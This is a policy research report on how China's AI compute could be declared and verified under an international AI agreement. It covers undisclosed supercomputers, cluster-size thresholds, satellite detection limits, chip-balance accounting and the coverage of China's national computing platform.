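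Less is known about two other state laboratories, Shanghai AI Laboratory and Zhejiang Lab in Hangzhou. It is unclear how many chips either laboratory owns and whether the national platform monitors them, so it is also unclear whether either owns a frontier-relevant cluster. The Shanghai laboratory publishes models that anyone can download, including InternLM's *Intern-S1-Pro*, which works with both images and text. A published model shows that its developers had access to a good deal of compute, but not who owned the chips. The laboratory's 1,500-kilometer training test with two operators suggests that it uses other organizations' data centers at least some of the time.

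### Supercomputers missing from the Top500

Supercomputing has a precedent for leaving a state-owned machine off a public list. The Top500 has ranked the world's fastest supercomputers twice a year since 1993. Operators enter voluntarily by running a standard test that measures how fast a machine solves a huge set of linear equations at FP64 precision.

Chinese machines often led the list in the 2010s. China stopped submitting systems in 2023 after years of US export controls, according to The Express Tribune (2026), but its operators had already begun to hold back their best machines. *Why Did China Keep Its Exascale Supercomputers Quiet?*, an article from late 2021, cited an unnamed source in reporting that two Chinese computers had passed 1 EFLOPS, which no machine on the list had then clearly reached with that test. One was Tianhe-3, with a peak of 1.3 EFLOPS.

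Jack Dongarra, who co-founded the Top500, suggested in 2023 that the operators kept these machines secret from foreigners because having the world's fastest computer might lead the US to further restrict technology sales to China, as Ling reported in *US guru says China’s supercomputer power may exceed all countries*. China's own Top 100 list also left them out, according to insideHPC's *Trying to Read China’s New Top 100 Supercomputing List* (2025). The list's leading entry had a peak of 620 PFLOPS, less than half of Tianhe-3's.

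Reporting resumed for one machine in June 2026, when LineShine, at the National Supercomputing Center in Shenzhen, entered the list in first place with 2.198 EFLOPS, according to TOP500's *LineShine Debuts at No. 1* (2026). Addison Snell, head of a supercomputing research firm, told reporters that he was surprised by the submission rather than by the speed. The older machines were not submitted, and in November TOP500 (2026) noted that no other big system from China had been reported.

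LineShine was probably safe to disclose because it uses Chinese processors, so the entry does not expose an American supplier. In *Report On The Chinese LineShine System* (2026), Dongarra gives the number of nodes, the memory and the peak speed at four levels of precision, but writes that the processor's manufacturer and production process are not stated. Those two details would help the US government find the factory and put pressure on it.

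Chinese operators have disclosed machines one at a time and left out some that foreign specialists already knew about. This doesn't show that China would break a binding agreement, because entering the Top500 is voluntary. Other governments could catch the omission of a known machine such as Tianhe-3 fairly easily by asking about it by name. They would have more trouble with a machine like LineShine before it first appeared on the list in 2026, three years after its developers started work.

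### The claim of a 6,000-fold gap

In April 2026 a newspaper comparison made Chinese secrecy look far greater than the evidence supports. The Star's *China’s dark compute power could be 6,000 times higher than current estimates* (2026), a reprint from the South China Morning Post, set MIIT's total of 1,882 EFLOPS against the compute of China's machines on the Top500. The official total was more than 6,000 times higher, which implies that the listed machines had about

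1,882 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 0.31 EFLOPS

Most of the difference comes from two errors in the comparison, although some experts, according to the article, thought it might reflect a "dark pool" of compute.

First, MIIT measures intelligent computing at FP16, while the Top500 uses FP64. The article estimates that the official total would fall to between 120 and 230 EFLOPS at FP64. That would shrink the gap from 6,000 times to between 400 and 750 times. This adjustment is rough because the ratio of FP16 to FP64 speed depends on the chip. The ratio is about 4 for LineShine, while the article's figures imply an average between 8 and 16.

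Second, the official total covers data centers across the country, while the Top500 covers individual machines whose owners chose to run a scientific test. Companies that train AI models or serve videos rarely run it. The 500 machines on the November 2026 list, which is worldwide, add up to 19.57 EFLOPS, according to Tom's Hardware's *China retains fastest supercomputer in the world crown* (2026). China's official total for March was 96 times that, and would still be 6 to 12 times as large after the adjustment for precision.

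The same method would produce a dark pool in the United States. The Star cites estimates that the US has 50 to 75 percent of the world's AI capacity. Half of the roughly 20 million H100e that Epoch AI counted worldwide at the end of 2025 is about 9,900 EFLOPS at FP16. That would be 500 times the total for the entire Top500 list, and the US has only 163 of those 500 machines, according to Qazinform's *Chinese supercomputer LineShine tops latest TOP500 global ranking* (2026).

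LineShine's entry shows that the ratio of MIIT's total to China's Top500 total means little. If China's other listed machines still have about 0.31 EFLOPS, its Top500 total is now 2.5 EFLOPS. The ratio has dropped from 6,000 to about 1,000 because one center submitted one machine, even though MIIT's total had grown to 2,592 EFLOPS by September. China does have undeclared supercomputers, but the known ones total a few EFLOPS at FP64 and cannot explain a gap of more than a hundred EFLOPS.

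### Zhengzhou and the supercomputing internet

The Zhengzhou cluster is much easier for the state to see and use. It is the core node of the national supercomputing internet, a network that gives universities, institutes and companies access to computers across the country. The Ministry of Science and Technology guided its construction, according to ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026), so a third ministry-level body runs a computing network, in addition to the National Data Administration and MIIT.

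The node had 30,000 accelerators when trial operation began in February 2026 and 60,000 in April, according to Chik's *China doubles ‘AI for science’ computing scale in 2 months*. By July it had reached the 100,000 level, and the whole supercomputing internet had pooled 250,000, according to *Core node of national supercomputing network goes online in Zhengzhou* (Wu, 2026). Sugon, a company affiliated with the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the node's chips. It calls the system Sugon 8000, according to *China launches domestically developed 100,000-card AI computing cluster* (Zhang, 2026).

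The node connects to the national computing network through the supercomputing internet, according to Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026). The core node also has its own dispatch role, which Global Times' *China’s national supercomputing internet ‘core node’ goes online* (2026) describes as building a national system to coordinate and assign computing resources. A declaration that drew on several of these platforms would have to list the 100,000 chips only once.

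Xataka's *China acaba de reunir 100.000 aceleradores nacionales en un superclúster* noted in July that Sugon has not published full specifications, but an earlier Sugon product gives an idea of the cluster's size. Pandaily's *Sugon Unveils scaleX 10,000-GPU Supercluster* reports that this product delivers just over 5 EFLOPS from 10,240 accelerators, or about 0.49 PFLOPS each. If the 100,000 Zhengzhou accelerators are similar and the 5 EFLOPS figure is for FP16, the cluster has 49,000 PFLOPS, about 2 percent of the national total. If Sugon measured at FP8, the cluster is worth half as many H100e.

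### Which of these machines could train a frontier model

The table applies the example run of 10^26 operations at 40 percent utilization to each machine with a published or estimated size. It assumes FP16 for every machine, but this is confirmed only for LineShine.

| Machine | Chips | PFLOPS | Time for 10^26 operations | National platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Brain II | Huawei Ascend | 1,000 (planned) | 8 years | Unclear |
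| LineShine | LX2 processors, no accelerators | 11,000 | 9 months | Unclear |
| Shenzhen city cluster | Chinese, maker unclear | 14,000 | 7 months | Unclear |
| Cloud Brain III | Ascend 910C | 16,000 (planned) | 6 months | Unclear; may not exist |
| Sugon 8000, Zhengzhou | Sugon accelerators | About 49,000 | 2 months | Connected |

LineShine would probably take longer than nine months. It has no separate accelerators, and each processor has only 32 gigabytes of fast memory, compared with 80 on an H100. Dongarra reports that its matrix units can exceed 40 percent utilization in individual calculations, but a complete training run nearly always achieves lower utilization than its best individual calculations. The machine also draws 42 megawatts for about 11,000 H100e, nearly twice as much power per H100e as Huawei's data center in Horinger. It is better suited to the work its users describe,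 such as climate forecasts and drug screening that combine simulation with AI. Jimmy Goodrich of the University of California told reporters that LineShine would not reach the top five if the hyperscalers submitted their systems.

Only Zhengzhou is left, and on paper it passes the test easily. It would finish the run in about four months even if Sugon's figure is at FP8. But Li Bin of Sugon told China Securities Journal (2026) in July that no large model could yet run on 100,000 cards. He blamed engineering problems and said that a model's performance was hard to improve even with that many cards, so Sugon needed to work with model developers on their algorithms. His statement is unusually good evidence because he had little reason to understate what his company's product could do.

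By October, more than 20 applications had run on the full system, according to Global Times. The examples Sugon presented were scientific, such as materials studies and simulations of celestial bodies. Many scientific programs need far less communication between chips than training a language model does, so these runs do not show that Sugon has solved the problem Li described.

Sugon claims to have done complete pre-training with leading Chinese model companies on about 10,000 cards, but Li did not name the companies or the models. At 0.49 PFLOPS each, 10,000 cards would need about 19 months for the example run, but two months to pre-train a model like DeepSeek's V4-Pro. The cluster is therefore useful today to developers a few months behind the frontier, and could become useful for larger runs if the engineers get more of its cards working on one job.

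Sugon already uses the system for inference, serving more than 400 models from it. Li estimated that the full system could handle 5 to 10 percent of China's demand for tokens. Sugon and a research institute in Beijing also plan a second system with 100,000 Chinese accelerators.

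## Declaring the largest clusters or declaring everything

A state could declare its AI compute by listing only the clusters above a set size, or by listing nearly every AI chip it has. The short list is easier to check because large data centers are hard to hide, but in China it could leave out most of the chips. A full list would include them, but outsiders could not currently tell whether it was missing a million H100e.

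### Thresholds in the existing proposals

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted detailed rules that come close to requiring a complete inventory. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American nonprofit. Their limits are strict because they want the United States and China to lead a worldwide halt to the development of AI far more capable than humans. The parties would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, about a tenth of what DeepSeek used to pre-train V4-Pro.

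Under the draft, every cluster of more than 16 H100e has to be in a declared site that inspectors can monitor. The main duties are:

- Within 120 days, each government submits a register that gives the location, type and number of the chips, how they are connected and, where available, their serial numbers. It updates the register at least every 90 days.
- Governments give 14 days' notice before anyone moves AI chips, and a joint technical body has to approve the move.
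- Broken chips count as working chips until the technical body has certified their destruction.

Owners would keep their chips, but those with clusters below 1,000 H100e would have to move them into larger sites.

A cluster also falls under the rules if it has more than 1,280 gigabytes of memory, the amount in 16 H100s. This clause would matter in China because the H20 is slow but has a lot of memory. An owner could have 106 H20s without exceeding the limit on speed, but 14 would exceed the limit on memory, so two ordinary eight-chip servers would have to be declared. Almost any Chinese AI center would be on the register. The average data center in Jiangsu has about 14 times the draft's limit on speed.

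The number 16 follows from the ban on large training runs. Sixteen H100s running FP8 at half their peak speed need two years to perform 10^24 operations, the draft's limit, so anyone who stays below the threshold would need more than two years to break the ban. An agreement that allowed larger runs could set a higher threshold. The example run of 10^26 operations is a hundred times the draft's limit, so the same two-year margin would give a threshold of 1,600 H100e.

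Other proposals also set low thresholds. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four set limits on training. Besides the draft agreement, two of the four also specify which clusters would need a license. *A Narrow Path*, by Miotti and colleagues, requires one above 10^17 operations a second, or about 100 H100s at FP16, and Aguirre's *Keep the Future Human* requires one above 10^18, or about 1,000 H100s. Both limits are far below 10,000 accelerators, the threshold Chinese officials use when counting large clusters.

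*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) concentrates on users who run thousands of AI chips for several months. It divides verification into checking that declared uses are as described and checking that there are no undeclared ones. The second task includes making sure that nobody has a hidden data center or a large, scattered collection of chips. A list of the largest clusters would help inspectors at known data centers but would do little to reveal scattered chips.

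In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) decline to set a fixed size. They expect the right threshold to fall over time because better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability to about a third each year. A model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken only about 1,000 in 2024. A cluster well below the threshold when governments sign an agreement could therefore become important two years later without adding any chips.

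### A list with half the chips

Suppose a country has 2 million H100e, about as much as mainland China had at the end of 2025, and its chips are distributed as in this invented example.

| Cluster size, H100e | Clusters | Average, H100e | Total, H100e |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 29,000 | 10 | 60,000 | 600,000 |
| 10,000–29,000 | 25 | 16,000 | 400,000 |
| 1,000–10,000 | 150 | 4,000 | 600,000 |
| Under 1,000 | 2,000 | 200 | 400,000 |

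If the country declares every cluster above 10,000 H100e, its list will have 35 entries, including all ten clusters large enough to complete the example run in 100 days, which requires about 29,000 H100s. The list will leave out a million H100e, half of the country's stock. An average cluster in the third row would need two years for the run, so the omission may be acceptable to a government that worries only about very large runs at a single site.

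It would be much less acceptable to a government that also worries about models slightly behind the frontier. None of the 150 clusters in the third row is on the list, and an average one could pre-train a model like V4-Pro in about 70 days. Lowering the threshold to 1,000 H100e would add them and raise the declared share from 50 to 80 percent. Declaring the last 20 percent would require another 2,000 entries.

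China's list might be less complete than the one in the example. At the end of 2025, the country's 42 clusters of at least 10,000 accelerators had roughly 18 percent of the officially counted national compute, or perhaps twice that. A list of these clusters would probably have omitted at least three fifths of the total.

Scher and colleagues expect a better result from starting with large clusters. They fitted a curve to data on known AI supercomputers and concluded that most chips are in relatively few facilities. That may well be true worldwide, since American companies own enormous sites. In China, cities and provinces have built many small centers, so the same size threshold would cover a smaller share of chips. That share is probably rising as Chinese companies build larger clusters. Epoch AI's estimates for Huawei's site in Horinger and the VNET campus in Ulanqab add up to 204,000 H100e,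 or 8 percent of the official total for September 2026.

Negotiators would also have to define a cluster. Epoch AI counts buildings as one data center if they are near each other, usually less than 10 kilometers apart, and share a hardware owner or an operator, even if they are not networked. This works for a catalog, but a treaty that used it might count a campus of unconnected buildings as one huge cluster. The draft agreement has a broader test. Chips form one cluster if they are in the same place, if the links between their servers exceed a combined 25 gigabits a second, or if they work together on a job. Inspectors can check the first two conditions with a floor plan and a network diagram, but for the third they need to know what the chips are doing.

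### Training across several sites

Declaring just the largest clusters works only if a frontier run needs a large cluster. Scher and Thiergart doubt that this will stay true if governments restrict large runs. Developers now put their chips in one place mainly because it is cheaper, and a state that wanted to break an agreement might accept the extra cost of spreading them out. Google has already trained its Gemini models across several data centers.

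In their example, a state splits a run that needs 100,000 H100s among 20 data centers with 5,000 each. They argue that a government could easily afford this even if it made the run 30 percent more expensive. The 30 percent figure is an assumption.

In the invented country, a 30 percent penalty raises the requirement for the example run from 29,000 to about 38,000 H100s. Ten of the 150 clusters in the third row would meet it and could finish the run in 94 days. The government's list would still be correct, because each cluster is below 10,000 H100e, but it would no longer show where the country could train a frontier model.

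In practice, coordinating ten sites would probably be harder than this. The 24-chip Chinese test over 2,000 kilometers was far smaller. Splitting also takes engineers, network capacity and time, which makes a secret project more likely to leak. The risk of splitting therefore weakens a largest-cluster declaration without making it useless. It weakens a declaration with a threshold of 1,000 H100e much less, because a developer would need 38 sites to stay below that threshold.

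Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments should track chips rather than data centers. They note that most data centers have no AI chips and that some run sensitive government systems, so inspecting them all would be slow and politically difficult. With a register of chips, inspectors could go straight to the relevant rooms. But a register requires a government to know where its chips are, and Scher and Thiergart knew of no country that had tracked them centrally.

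### Which sites satellites can find

Other governments would test a declaration of the largest clusters by looking for large sites missing from it. Data centers are recognizable in satellite images mainly by their cooling equipment. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that satellites reliably find those drawing more than about 10 megawatts, which they equate with 10,000 H100e, but may miss smaller ones.

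| Site, H100e | Power | Visible from outside | Chance of detection without concealment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 100 MW | Very large buildings and power lines | High |
| 10,000 | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers on a fairly small building | High |
| 1,000 | About 1 MW | Chillers like those of a hospital or hotel | Much lower |
| 100 | About 0.1 MW | Little; the equipment fits in a 12-meter container | Very low |

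Electricity records have the same problem. Researchers have estimated that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts, few enough for inspectors to check. The estimate rises to between 10,000 and 30,000 for data centers above 0.1 megawatts, and millions of ordinary businesses use about as much power as those smaller sites.

The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes from one test of a program that Joshua Clymer wrote in 2025 to recognize data centers in satellite images. The program found every data center above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. The test included nothing between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the real limit could be anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that they rely on a single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better.

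The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* is more cautious. It concentrates on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, because smaller ones may be in existing buildings or city centers without clear visual signs. This range was a choice of subject, not a measured limit, but it suggests that analysts find 10-megawatt sites much harder to study. In the study's two cases, in the United Arab Emirates and Tennessee, the images also differed from what companies had announced.

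The number of H100e that a megawatt can power depends on the hardware. Huawei's site in Horinger uses about 2.1 kilowatts for each H100e. At that rate, 10 megawatts would power only about 4,800 H100e, half the number that Koopmanschap and Barten give. Satellites should therefore reveal smaller clusters if the chips are Huawei's. Smuggled Nvidia chips need less power for the same work, so a cluster of them could be larger before it reached 10 megawatts.

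Finding a building is easier than counting the chips inside it. Satellite images do not show the number or type of chips. An analyst can use a site's power supply and cooling to estimate the most it could hold, but a half-empty building can look much like a full one. If China declared 50,000 H100e at a site with room for 100,000, only an inspection would show whether the figure was too low.

Koopmanschap and Barten add that Epoch AI's catalog of large data centers had located only 15 percent of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. The original source, Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub*, reported that 13 American sites had about 2.5 million of the roughly 15 million H100e delivered by then, so the 15 percent belongs with the smaller total. The same sites would have 12 percent of 20.2 million. Both totals are in H100e, not physical chips.

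The 15 percent figure is also out of date. By September 2026 the catalog covered 86 sites with 44 percent of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. On 6 November the share was 45 percent, with a 90 percent range of 30 to 78 percent, according to Epoch AI's *Methodology*. The catalog's rapid growth suggests that the 15 percent mostly reflected how many sites Epoch had examined, rather than how many could be found.

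Even the newer share is a poor guide to China, because most of the catalog's sites are in the United States, where developers file permits and announce their projects. Researchers combine these records with the images. The two Chinese sites above contain about a tenth of the estimated 2 million H100e on the mainland at the end of 2025. Epoch may have found others, but outsiders have clearly located much less Chinese than American compute.

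All these limits assume that nobody is trying to hide the site. Koopmanschap and Barten think other governments could not rule out deliberately hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although the largest would be difficult to conceal. They consider this part of their analysis very uncertain. If they are right, other governments could not rule out a hidden cluster just big enough for the example run. Satellites alone could then check a declaration of the largest clusters only for sites several times bigger than a developer needs for that run.

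People who work with the chips may notice activity that satellite images don't show. Baker and colleagues propose whistleblower programs, interviews with staff and ordinary intelligence work, which they consider closer to ready than most technical methods. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal they are. Smaller clusters have fewer staff, so these methods also work less well for them.

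### Balancing the number of chips

A complete inventory can be checked without finding every building. Over a country's whole history with AI chips, the numbers should satisfy

chips made + chips imported − chips re-exported − chips retired = chips declared

If the left side is larger, the difference is the undeclared remainder. The sum works best when done separately for each chip model, because a total in H100e could balance even if one owner left out 1,000 H100s and another declared 6,700 H20s that did not exist.

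Inspectors would still have to check that the declared chips are at their registered locations. They could do this with little effort by checking a random sample. If one entry in a hundred is false, inspectors who check 300 entries have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one false entry. But they can sample only from the register, so they would miss chips that nobody entered. Scher and Thiergart also suggest continuous monitoring, for example with cameras, because owners could move chips between visits.

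The table shows the balance for mainland China at the end of 2025. It uses Epoch AI's estimate for smuggled chips and Aqib Zakaria's estimates in ChinaTalk for the rest.

| Item | Estimate, H100e | 90% range | Records that could narrow it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Made by Chinese companies | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Factory, memory and packaging records |
| Legally imported | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | Nvidia's and AMD's sales, customs |
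| Smuggled in | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million | Sellers' and buyers' records, if they exist |
| Re-exported | Not known | – | Customs |
| Retired | Not known | – | Owners' records |

The first three items add up to about 2 million H100e. The range for smuggled chips alone is 1.3 million wide, which is enough compute for 45 clusters that could each finish the example run in 100 days. It is this wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling has come to light. Scher and colleagues, the draft agreement's researchers, are no more certain. They estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have been smuggled into China.

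If China declared 2 million H100e for that date, the total would match the central estimate, but that would be weak evidence that the inventory was complete. Smuggling could still be near the top of its range, in which case more than 900,000 H100e would be missing from the declaration even if the other two estimates were exactly right.

Solving the smuggling problem would not be enough either. The range for Chinese-made chips spans 540,000 H100e, enough for about 18 more clusters of that size. The Chinese government could narrow it by opening the production records of Huawei and its suppliers, though other governments would want to check those records. Koopmanschap and Barten argue that chips are easy to track from the factory because a handful of companies, above all TSMC in Taiwan, make most of the world's advanced ones. This argument is weaker for China, which makes some of its own chips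 and would have to let inspectors into its factories.

The draft agreement would require a certificate for every chip destroyed after it takes effect, but chips that broke earlier would have none. If China said that 5 percent of its 2 million H100e had already failed, 100,000 H100e would be subtracted from the balance. Inspectors could not confirm the claim unless the owners had kept the broken chips.

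Estimates based on AI workloads cannot close the gap. In ChinaTalk, Nick Corvino attributed about 32 percent of the compute in use to surveillance, military-related AI, recommendation systems and unknown uses, the categories he found hardest to estimate. Tracing chips to their owners has worked better in other countries. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch AI could name the companies that owned 15.7 million of the 20.2 million H100e worldwide. It assigned another 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to other owners.

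From these figures they infer that perhaps a million H100e worldwide have no traceable owner, which would roughly limit the size of the largest hidden cluster. That limit is doubtful because Epoch AI's *FAQ* states that Epoch has no definitive breakdown of the "other" owners, and Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) shows that correcting one accounting error changed that group's total by about a million. The limit is even more doubtful for China, because Epoch does not divide the Chinese total among companies and the 1.12 million apparently excludes smuggled chips.

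Governments may know more than the public estimates suggest. Zakaria wrote in ChinaTalk that he hoped the US government had a credible secret estimate, and Nvidia's shipment records would help it make one. If the register contained serial numbers, American officials could compare them with those records and see which chips sold to other countries had ended up in China. This would test the register's entries for smuggled chips, but it would not find smuggled chips that China had left out.

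### Starting with the largest clusters

Governments could change the kind of declaration over time. Scher and colleagues suggest a schedule that starts with the largest clusters and works down to smaller ones.

| Time after the agreement takes effect | Clusters that authorities have located |
|---|---|
| Day 1 | Over 10,000 H100e |
| Day 10 | Over 1,000 H100e |
| Day 100 | Over 100 H100e |
| Two years | Over 16 H100e |

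The schedule fits poorly with the draft's rules, which require a register of all clusters above 16 H100e within 120 days. Governments would have to certify the list as complete while officials were still looking for the smallest clusters. A provisional register with a later deadline for small clusters would be more honest.

Scher and colleagues recognize that a slow start also gives owners time to hide chips. Starting slowly may still be the only practical approach, and the Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 is a precedent. It banned nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but not underground, because tests there were hard to detect. A Chinese declaration could likewise begin with the sites that other governments can check. Its first stage would cover the 42 large clusters and those built since, and would not require companies to account for every server with smuggled chips.

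The chips China already has would be the difficult part. Scher and colleagues argue that governments can't ignore these chips and track only new ones, because the danger depends on the number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If 100,000 H100e are missing when an agreement starts, they can still train a model after the country's declared stock has doubled, and better algorithms will make that model better. People who would track only new chips point out that once inspectors follow those chips from the factory to the data center, the error in the balance stops growing and the old stock becomes a smaller share of the total.

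## Could the national network support a complete declaration?

The national computing network could not support a complete declaration on its own. At the end of 2025, the monitoring platform probably covered about two fifths of the AI compute that Chinese companies and institutions used, and a smaller share of the compute best suited to training frontier models. The network would be more useful for checking an inventory built from other records, mainly those of chipmakers and large technology companies. No Chinese or foreign author appears to have proposed using the network for an international declaration.

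### The share of compute inside the network

ChinaTalk's estimate of 2.8 million H100e is a suitable total to measure the network against, because it includes the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. The official total for the same date equals about 1.61 million H100e. In March 2026 the hubs had over 80 percent of the official total and the platform monitored about 72 percent of it, CGTN reported. If the monitored share was the same at the end of 2025, the platform covered

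1.61 million × 0.72 ÷ 2.8 million ≈ 41%

of the compute in ChinaTalk's count. The table repeats the calculation for the other tests.

| Test | H100e inside | Share inside | Share outside | Share inside, if ChinaTalk's total is 4.8 or 1.8 million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Counted in the official total | 1.61 million | 57% | 43% | 33–89% |
| Located in a hub | 1.29 million | 46% | 54% | 27–71% |
| Owned by the state | Not known | – | – | – |
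| Monitored by the platform | 1.16 million | 41% | 59% | 24–64% |
| Dispatchable by the platform | 111,000 | 4% | 96% | 2–6% |

These shares are rough calculations, not published statistics. They combine totals from December with hub and monitoring shares from March, and the monitored share has fallen since then. The highest figures in the last column are unrealistic because a total of 1.8 million H100e would leave only about 1.2 million inside China, less than the official count.

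The official total may also cover different chips from ChinaTalk's count. If the March shares apply to ChinaTalk's own figure for the mainland, 52 percent of all the compute was in hubs and 47 percent was on the platform. If all smuggled chips are outside the network, the shares drop to 39 and 35 percent. Under any of these assumptions, at least half of the compute was unmonitored.

### Weighting the pools by their use at the frontier

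The first four pools in the next table add up to the total stock. The other pools overlap with those four and with each other, so adding them would count some compute more than once.

| Pool (how it is counted) | H100e | Confidence | Value for frontier AI | In the network? | Who could declare it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports (origin) | 460,000 | Good | Mixed; nearly half is H20s | Probably most | Owners; Nvidia and AMD could confirm totals |
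| Chinese-made chips (origin) | 904,000 | Fair | Growing, but software lags | Probably most | Owners and chipmakers |
| Smuggled chips (origin) | 452,000–660,000 | Poor | High per chip; cluster sizes unclear | Some, perhaps unrecognized | Owners, if they dared |
| Chips used abroad (place) | 600,000–1 million | Poor | High; many are Blackwells | No | Host countries or Chinese users |
| Five technology companies' mainland chips (owner) | 330,000–800,000 | Poor | High | Mostly in hubs; monitoring unclear | The companies |
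| Four independent developers' training chips (user) | Thousands to low tens of thousands each | Fair | High | Some in hubs | Developers and their cloud suppliers |
| City and telecom centers (owner) | Not known | – | Mostly inference | Probably most | Operators |
| Zhengzhou research node (owner) | About 50,000 | Fair | Useful for smaller training runs | Yes | Its operator |
| Military and defense universities (owner) | Up to 3,500 in published records | Poor | Low for the known part | Unlikely | The central government |

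We can crudely weight the pools by counting only the chips that developers most want for training. ChinaTalk's figures for legally imported A100s, A800s and H800s add up to 217,000 H100e. Adding smuggled chips and those used abroad brings the total to 1.7 million H100e. The platform covered 9 percent of this compute if it monitored 72 percent of the legal imports and no smuggled chips, or 28 percent if it also monitored 72 percent of the smuggled chips.

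This calculation may understate the network's coverage because it ignores the Huawei chips on which Zhipu reportedly trained a competitive model. Adding the Ascend 910Cs raises the range to 23–38 percent, still below the unweighted 41 percent. The network covers China's less important compute better than its more important compute, mainly because the chips used abroad are valuable and outside the network.

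### What the network offers a declaration

Few governments have anything like the platform's running list of more than a thousand facilities. The list resembles the registry that Scher and Thiergart suggest for data centers above 1 megawatt, or about 1,000 H100s. They think a government could set up such a registry in under a year. In the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, each government finds the chips in its own territory, and international inspectors then check that it did so thoroughly and in good faith. The network would help China with the first task, finding the chips.

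The Chinese government also has its own reasons to want a good count. According to Economic Information Daily, a state newspaper, MIIT's platform was meant partly to give a clearer picture of existing resources. In September 2026, the State Council called for stronger monitoring and dispatch. People's Daily describes the aim of the national platform as "one ledger" for the country's compute. False entries would hurt officials who rely on such a ledger to plan power lines and new data centers, so it is more credible than a list they compiled only for foreigners.

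MIIT has also connected provinces faster than planned. According to Yicai Global's *First 10 Provinces Connect to China's National Computing Power Platform*, ten provincial platforms had joined its system in August 2025, and the ministry aimed to connect 20 by the end of that year and all 31 by 2028. All 31 had joined by September 2026. The number of compute suppliers on the platform rose from just over 100 to more than 200, People's Posts and Telecommunications News reported. That is still few for a country where one province has 284 data centers, although a supplier can own several.

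The government could also reach many of the country's most important private clusters, without searching for them, by making monitoring a condition of building in the hubs. Ulanqab, in the Inner Mongolia hub, had attracted 89 data center projects by the end of June 2026, with a total investment of more than 500 billion yuan, according to Lianhe Zaobao. Huawei, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek all have projects there.

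### Objections and replies

The platform is a poor substitute for a chip register because it measures compute and doesn't count chips or record their owners. Record counts in official systems can also mislead. UDN reports that MIIT's separate "computing internet" platform had assigned 11.98 million identifiers and pooled 362,000 PFLOPS by the end of September. That averages 0.03 PFLOPS per identifier, a fifth of the speed of an H20, so an identifier does not stand for one AI chip.

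Officials could add the missing details. Shanghai's data bureau already requires suppliers that join its platform to report the type and scale of their compute, and Xiamen's interface document provides for daily reports from connected centers. The national technical rules are still unfinished. SESEC's *China’s National Integrated Computing Network Framework Takes Shape with Draft Standards* (2026), a report for European companies, lists 12 standards that officials began drafting in January 2026, including one for the monitoring interface and one for measuring compute. A field for the model and number of chips would be easy to add while the rules are unfinished, but an optional standard would not require anyone to fill it in.

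Many private owners may never connect. In Shanghai, only companies that apply to join take on the duty to report. MIIT's interconnection plan sets targets for 2026 and 2028 only for "public" compute, which apparently means capacity that owners offer to others. Dowson Tong, who runs Tencent's cloud business, told China Securities Journal that Tencent had long been short of compute and that the key was to use its own well. Tencent's capital spending grew only 3 percent in 2025 because it could not buy enough GPUs. A company in that position gains little from a marketplace for spare chips. The government could still require Tencent to report its clusters without asking it to give up any computing time, but this would take a new rule.

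No independent body appears to check the reports, and national electricity figures are too coarse to replace an audit. China's computing centers used 170 billion kilowatt-hours in 2025, according to People's Daily. A million H100e running at full power all year would use 9 to 18 billion kilowatt-hours, depending on the chips, or 5 to 11 percent of that total. A cluster of 29,000 H100e, large enough for the example training run, would use at most 0.3 percent. Electricity records for individual sites would be far more useful, because an inspector could compare a data center's bill with the compute it reported.

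An entry in PFLOPS looks the same whether the compute comes from smuggled H100s or Huawei Ascends, so owners of smuggled chips can report it with little risk. If the Chinese government added chip models to the reports and shared them with Washington, the data would be much more useful for a declaration, but these owners would have a strong reason to disconnect. An agreement could offer them a one-time amnesty from US sanctions, but Washington might refuse to reward smuggling, and Chinese buyers would have to trust the next US administration to honor the amnesty.

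The military has its own reasons to keep its data centers out of the network, but it also uses civilian compute. ICDS, an Estonian defense institute, expects "East Data, West Computing" to help the military develop and deploy AI (ICDS 2025). Military use could therefore take place inside the network even if military data centers stay outside it. Running that work on network chips would help inspectors count them, but it could also make Beijing less willing to let inspectors in.

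Beijing might refuse to share the platform's data anyway. Network scientist Liu Yunjie wrote in the Communist Party's main theoretical journal that computing power was a matter of national security and that China needed its own high-speed computing network to protect its digital sovereignty, according to Ginger River Review's translation. But China could make a declaration without giving foreigners live access, by submitting a list for a fixed date and letting inspectors visit a sample of the sites.

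No improvement to a domestic monitoring system will make it cover overseas chips, such as those in a Malaysian cluster. This gap may grow if US rules allow it. A government roadmap from November 2026 calls for more Chinese data centers and cloud infrastructure abroad, according to *China's 2030 roadmap puts 6G and computing networks in focus* (2026). Chinese companies could report these chips, but that information would come from the companies, not the network.

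### Energy, license and loan records

Other Chinese records could fill some of the gaps at home. A large data center needs an energy review before construction can start. If a project will use energy equal to at least 10,000 tonnes of coal a year, the provincial authorities carry out the review, according to Mondaq's *算力中心的MaaS服务合规进阶*, a legal guide for computing centers. Converted by heat content, that is

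10,000 × 8,141 kWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 9,300 kW

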